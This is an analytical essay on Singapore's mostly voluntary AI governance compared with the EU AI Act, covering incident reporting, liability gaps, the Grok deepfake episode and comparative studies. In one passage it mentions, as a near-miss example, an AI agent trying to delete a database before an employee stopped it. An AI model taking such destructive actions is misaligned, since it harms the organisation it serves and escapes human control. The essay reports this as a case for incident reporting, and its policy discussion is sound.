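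That same month, Singapore joined the European Commission and 21 other countries in a declaration calling for frontier AI to stay under human control. At a follow-up meeting on 28 October, Lawrence Wong proposed a pilot for reporting AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). Interested countries would agree on categories of incident and what to report about each, then work out how to share the information securely. They would consider a wider system only after seeing what worked.

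Wong argued that most knowledge about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while the governments and businesses that use the models also see failures and near misses. Existing reporting duties may not cover these. In Singapore, an organisation must report a serious leak of personal data, but if its AI agent tried to delete a database and an employee stopped it in time, the organisation might not have to report it. The pilot could fill that gap without a domestic law if organisations volunteered the information. But a near miss is embarrassing to disclose, and competitors might not disclose theirs, so a useful system may eventually need a legal duty to report or legal protection for those who do.

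On 18 November Gan Kim Yong, the deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, announced three national AI missions for finance: preventing financial crime, financing small businesses and making transactions by AI agents safe (Gan, 2026, *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*). The third gives the work on checkpoints more political weight, but a mission is a programme of work and does not oblige banks to do anything.

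## Is it a sound alternative to the EU AI Act?

Singapore's approach is a reasonable alternative for harms that an existing regulator can detect and penalize. It is weaker when the fault lies in the model, or when a company's AI hurts someone even though the company was careful. Nobody has yet measured whether either system reduces harm, so the debate is mostly about which risks each set of rules can cover.

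### The case for it

The first claim is that existing law already covers many AI harms. *Assurance as Infrastructure*, by Lim How Khang, gives the fullest version and argues that Singapore enforces these laws. MAS imposed S$27.45 million in penalties on nine financial institutions in July 2025. By early 2026 the authorities had issued two orders to Meta and one each to Apple and Google under the Online Criminal Harms Act. Parliament can also fill gaps quickly, as it did when it passed the ban on election deepfakes in about five weeks. The MAS penalties were for weak controls on money laundering, so they show that MAS is willing to punish banks but not how it would handle a faulty model.

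Lim, a law and computing academic at Singapore Management University, also identifies the approach's main weakness. Most AI harms occur when a bank, clinic or employer uses a system, and a regulator can see them. A fault in the underlying model, or an AI-enabled cyberattack from abroad, may involve no company in Singapore and no obvious regulator. Lim expects security agencies or future laws to deal with such cases. But an agency that responds to an attack does not make the developer test its model beforehand. The EU AI Act requires such testing for the most powerful models.

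A second argument is that testing standards are too immature to mandate. In February 2026 Cai Yinzhou asked whether IMDA would require content filters and watermarks for high-risk AI tools, and how the ministry would audit models against the Model Framework. MDDI (2026) replied on 25 February that testing standards and technical solutions were "still developing" and that it would update its policies as they matured, but it did not describe any audit. Five days earlier, in *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level*, Teo (2026) had explained more fully that badly targeted rules could give citizens a "false promise" of protection. If the law required watermarks, for instance, people might trust any image without one, although a forger could use a model that doesn't add them.

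This is a good argument against mandatory tests with a pass mark. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) found that governments mostly name the test they want without saying what would count as passing. But the argument is a poor one against simpler duties that need no testing standard, such as telling people they are talking to a chatbot or reporting a serious incident. MDDI (2026) has kept even chatbot disclosures voluntary.

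Teo herself argued much of the opposing case at the February panel. IKEA tests a sofa before selling it, she said, and it is unreasonable to expect the users of AI to impose safety conditions themselves. She concluded that policymakers must work out where to make requirements mandatory and where industry arrangements, such as insurance, might work better. In July she said that the risks of AI agents were not completely understood (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). That is a reason to avoid detailed rules for now, but also to avoid leaving the decision to deploy an agent entirely to the company that profits from it.

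The third claim is that guidance is quicker to revise than a statute. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) adds that guidance can help firms before anyone agrees on binding rules. However, a quick revision protects people only if companies act on it. Lim's example of the five-week statute also weakens the argument, because a parliament that can legislate so fast has less need to rely on guidance. Singapore could reply that the election ban was short and narrow, whereas advice on AI agents is long and changes often. According to EDB, Teo has described her approach to technology law as adding "building blocks" as the government's understanding grows. Still, a short law could require companies to assess an agent's risks and leave IMDA free to revise its advice on how to do so.

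The fourth claim is about Singapore's size. Allen, Loo and Luna Campoverde (2025) suggest in *Governing intelligence* that a small importer of technology can avoid clashing with the US, the EU and China, which all regulate AI differently, by not adopting binding rules. Lim adds that Singapore cannot change how companies build frontier models through domestic law alone. Teo often compares AI with aviation, saying that Singapore owns neither Boeing nor Airbus but cannot run an air hub without caring about aircraft safety. The comparison probably supports binding rules better than voluntary ones. Singapore applies mandatory safety rules to aircraft it did not build, and those rules are compatible with other countries' because they follow international standards.

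Compatibility also depends on other countries recognising tests done in Singapore, and Lim concedes that assurance is of little use if nobody else accepts it. AsiaOne reports that Singapore plans to promote common testing tools for agents when it chairs ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, in 2027.

Finally, ministers say that the effects of EU-style rules are unclear. In May 2026 Patrick Tay, a member of parliament, asked for risk assessments, human oversight, a right to know and penalties where employers use AI, instead of voluntary frameworks. The Ministry of Manpower's *Written Answer to PQ on Strengthening Safeguards for Employment-Related AI* (2026) noted that the EU and US had legislated while the UK and Australia had published non-binding guidelines, and said that the effectiveness of "these measures" was not clear. That was true, partly because the EU's duties for hiring tools had not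 started. But the ministry's doubt covers both the laws and the guidelines, so it is not a reason to prefer voluntary guidance. The ministry said it was studying the matter with employers and unions before choosing an approach. That is a fair response to uncertainty, though job applicants bear the risk in the meantime.

### Objections to the whole approach

Tay's question raises the most obvious objection, that a company can ignore a framework without penalty. Prabhakar and colleagues make the same point about Singapore's frameworks. Lim answers that voluntary guidance can become a requirement in practice if government buyers, insurers and business customers insist on it. For example, a bank could refuse to buy an untested chatbot. This pressure would probably have little effect on a company that sells a companion app directly to teenagers, who are unlikely to ask whether it was tested.

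Prabhakar and colleagues also object that the frameworks create no general right of redress. A person harmed by an AI system in Singapore has to rely on existing law, such as data protection, contract or negligence. The EU AI Act goes only somewhat further. It lets people complain to a supervisory authority and ask for an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but it does not give them compensation.

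Self-assessment is a weakness in both systems. Schwab and colleagues found self-assessment in 90 of the 136 provisions on evaluating AI that they collected, and the EU lets most providers of high-risk systems check their own work. Unlike the EU, Singapore also lets companies choose whether to be checked at all. The firms that volunteer are probably more careful than average, so AI Verify is likely to miss those that most need it. Allen and colleagues warn more broadly that voluntary compliance may not provide enough accountability as generative AI spreads, and suggest adding stronger measures.

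The hardest objection to answer is that a language model can cause serious harm despite reasonable precautions, the concern behind Cai's May question about strict liability. MDDI is studying whether the law leaves a gap here, and it very likely does. Suppose a clinic tests a chatbot properly and follows every relevant guideline, but the chatbot tells a patient having a heart attack to rest at home. Negligence law compensates the patient only if someone failed to take reasonable care. The clinic could cite its compliance with the guidelines as evidence of reasonable care, so good guidance might even make the patient's claim harder to win.

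Contract law might help, depending on what the clinic promised. Allen and colleagues note that Singapore has no product liability law. The 2024 generative AI framework did mention no-fault insurance as a possible safety net. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from 9 December 2026 and lets an injured person claim without proving negligence, though they must still show that the product was defective. The directive is separate from the AI Act, and Singapore could pass a similar law without regulating AI in general.

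### The Grok deepfakes

In December 2025 the social network X launched an image-editing feature for its chatbot, Grok, and people used it to make sexualised pictures of others without their consent. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated three million photorealistic sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of them appeared to show children, according to a letter from British MPs on TheyWorkForYou (2026).

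Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January. Malaysia's block was to last until X had effective safeguards, but users could bypass it with a VPN or minor changes to their settings, Marketing-Interactive reported. Both governments restored access within weeks, after X offered further safeguards.

Singapore did not block Grok. He Ting Ru, an opposition MP, asked about orders against X and an outright ban. In its reply on 3 February, MDDI (2026) announced neither and said that, as of January, the police had received no reports about such images made with Grok. People in Singapore may still have been affected, since victims may not know that an image exists or may not want to report it. In a reply to Cassandra Lee the same day, MDDI (2026) said that IMDA was in talks with X and cited the binding codes that require large social media services to moderate content and handle users' reports. The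 new law that would let victims seek redress had not yet taken effect.

The EU's AI Act did not yet ban such tools. The European Commission instead opened an investigation of X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Individual governments also applied pressure. Bernama (2026) reported that the Irish minister Niamh Smyth expressed "serious dismay" to X and remained concerned about the separate Grok app. The ban on nudification apps took effect in December, almost a year after the images spread.

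In January, therefore, the two systems worked in much the same way. Both relied on platform law, and the EU's horizontal AI law did not give it a quicker remedy. X restricted Grok's images worldwide, so it is hard to say whether the blocks, the investigation or the talks prompted the change.

The two systems now differ more in how they handle harmful images. According to Teo, Singapore's new law requires online services to remove such images once someone has notified them. That suits a platform carrying a few images made elsewhere, but at 190 a minute Grok would have produced more than 270,000 a day, far too many for victims to find and report. The EU's ban applies to the tool, so it could prevent images from being made, but it is only days old and its effect will depend on enforcement. Neither law can easily stop someone from running an openly available model at home. Teo acknowledged this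 way around companies' safeguards in CNA's *Existing safeguards by AI companies insufficient as models grow more capable* (2026).

The ban is also narrow enough that Singapore could copy it as a targeted law, so the episode is better evidence for banning this kind of tool than for passing a general AI act.

### What the EU's delay shows

The EU postponed its high-risk duties largely because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late. Prabhakar and colleagues note that the Act depends on those standards. Schwab and colleagues report that general-purpose models still have no harmonised standard, and that the detailed code of practice for them binds only the companies that signed it. This supports MDDI's claim that standards were not ready.

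The AI Act's high-risk duties do not yet protect an applicant in Berlin whom a hiring tool treats unfairly, and Singapore has no comparable duty. The EU's delay therefore does not show that voluntary rules protect people. Only the EU has set a date for such duties to start, and it could move that date again. The EU's first bans and its duties for general-purpose models started in 2025, before the standards were complete. This suggests that a government can make simple duties binding first and add those that need detailed standards later.

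### What comparative studies have found

Schwab and colleagues compared rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including Singapore and the EU. They read the official texts and recorded each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Most jurisdictions covered at least three of these areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on evaluation, six were in binding law. Two of those six bind the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea, although the paper's abstract counts only the EU.

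The study groups Singapore with India because both publish testing methods without requiring anyone to use them. It describes AI Verify as one of the few government toolkits that name specific technical attacks. It also finds that, of the eleven jurisdictions with a public body for evaluating AI, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. The researchers based their categories partly on the EU AI Act and admit that this favours the EU. They also recorded the contents of the texts rather than how companies behave, which may understate the force of guidance. One Japanese interviewee told them that companies in Japan take ministry guidance to mean "obey".

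Prabhakar and colleagues designed a method for scoring national AI policy from 1 to 5 on each of 25 criteria. Their paper gives no overall country scores, but in its one worked example, on legal force, the EU's and South Korea's AI laws would score 5 and Singapore's Model Framework would score 2. They stress that these scores don't measure quality, because Singapore's guidance can describe a practice more clearly than a broadly worded law.

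An earlier comparison of generative AI rules in six regions, which Allen and colleagues summarise, found that Singapore's approach was the only one to deal fully with toxic output but had significant gaps in five of 15 areas, including users' rights and control. All three studies compare documents, so they can show that Singapore's guidance on testing AI is stronger than its requirements to test it, but not whether people there suffer more harm.

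### Could other countries copy it?

Lim says that the model "may not be a universal template", and Allen and colleagues warn that parts of it may not work at all in other ASEAN countries. Singapore's voluntary frameworks operate alongside well-funded regulators and a government with a secure majority that can pass a law in weeks. A company that ignores the guidance has reason to expect a binding rule if things go wrong. The frameworks are easy to copy, and ASEAN's 2024 guide on AI closely resembles them. But a country with weak data protection or slow courts would copy only the voluntary part of the system. Lim therefore puts enforceable digital laws first in the list of lessons for others.

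Singapore may also benefit from rules made elsewhere. Many multinationals there sell in Europe, so they will have to comply with the AI Act anyway. Sources disagree about how much of that compliance reaches Singapore. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a company can sell the same model everywhere and give the full documentation only to European customers, and another that the safety measures in the EU's code change the model itself, so users everywhere get them. If both are right, Singapore would gain more from EU rules on frontier models than from those on hiring tools. A country with fewer multinationals would probably gain less, and the benefit would shrink if Europe also relied on voluntary rules.

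Other Asian governments have passed AI laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, sets duties for high-impact uses and, separately, for very large models, but Schwab and colleagues found that it has no channel for reporting serious incidents. Vietnam's general AI law, which also sorts systems by risk, took effect in March 2026. Japan's 2025 AI law lets the government request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose non-compliance, but creates no fines for companies. Singapore could adopt a law like Japan's and keep most of its present approach, though such a law would not include the penalties Tay asked about.
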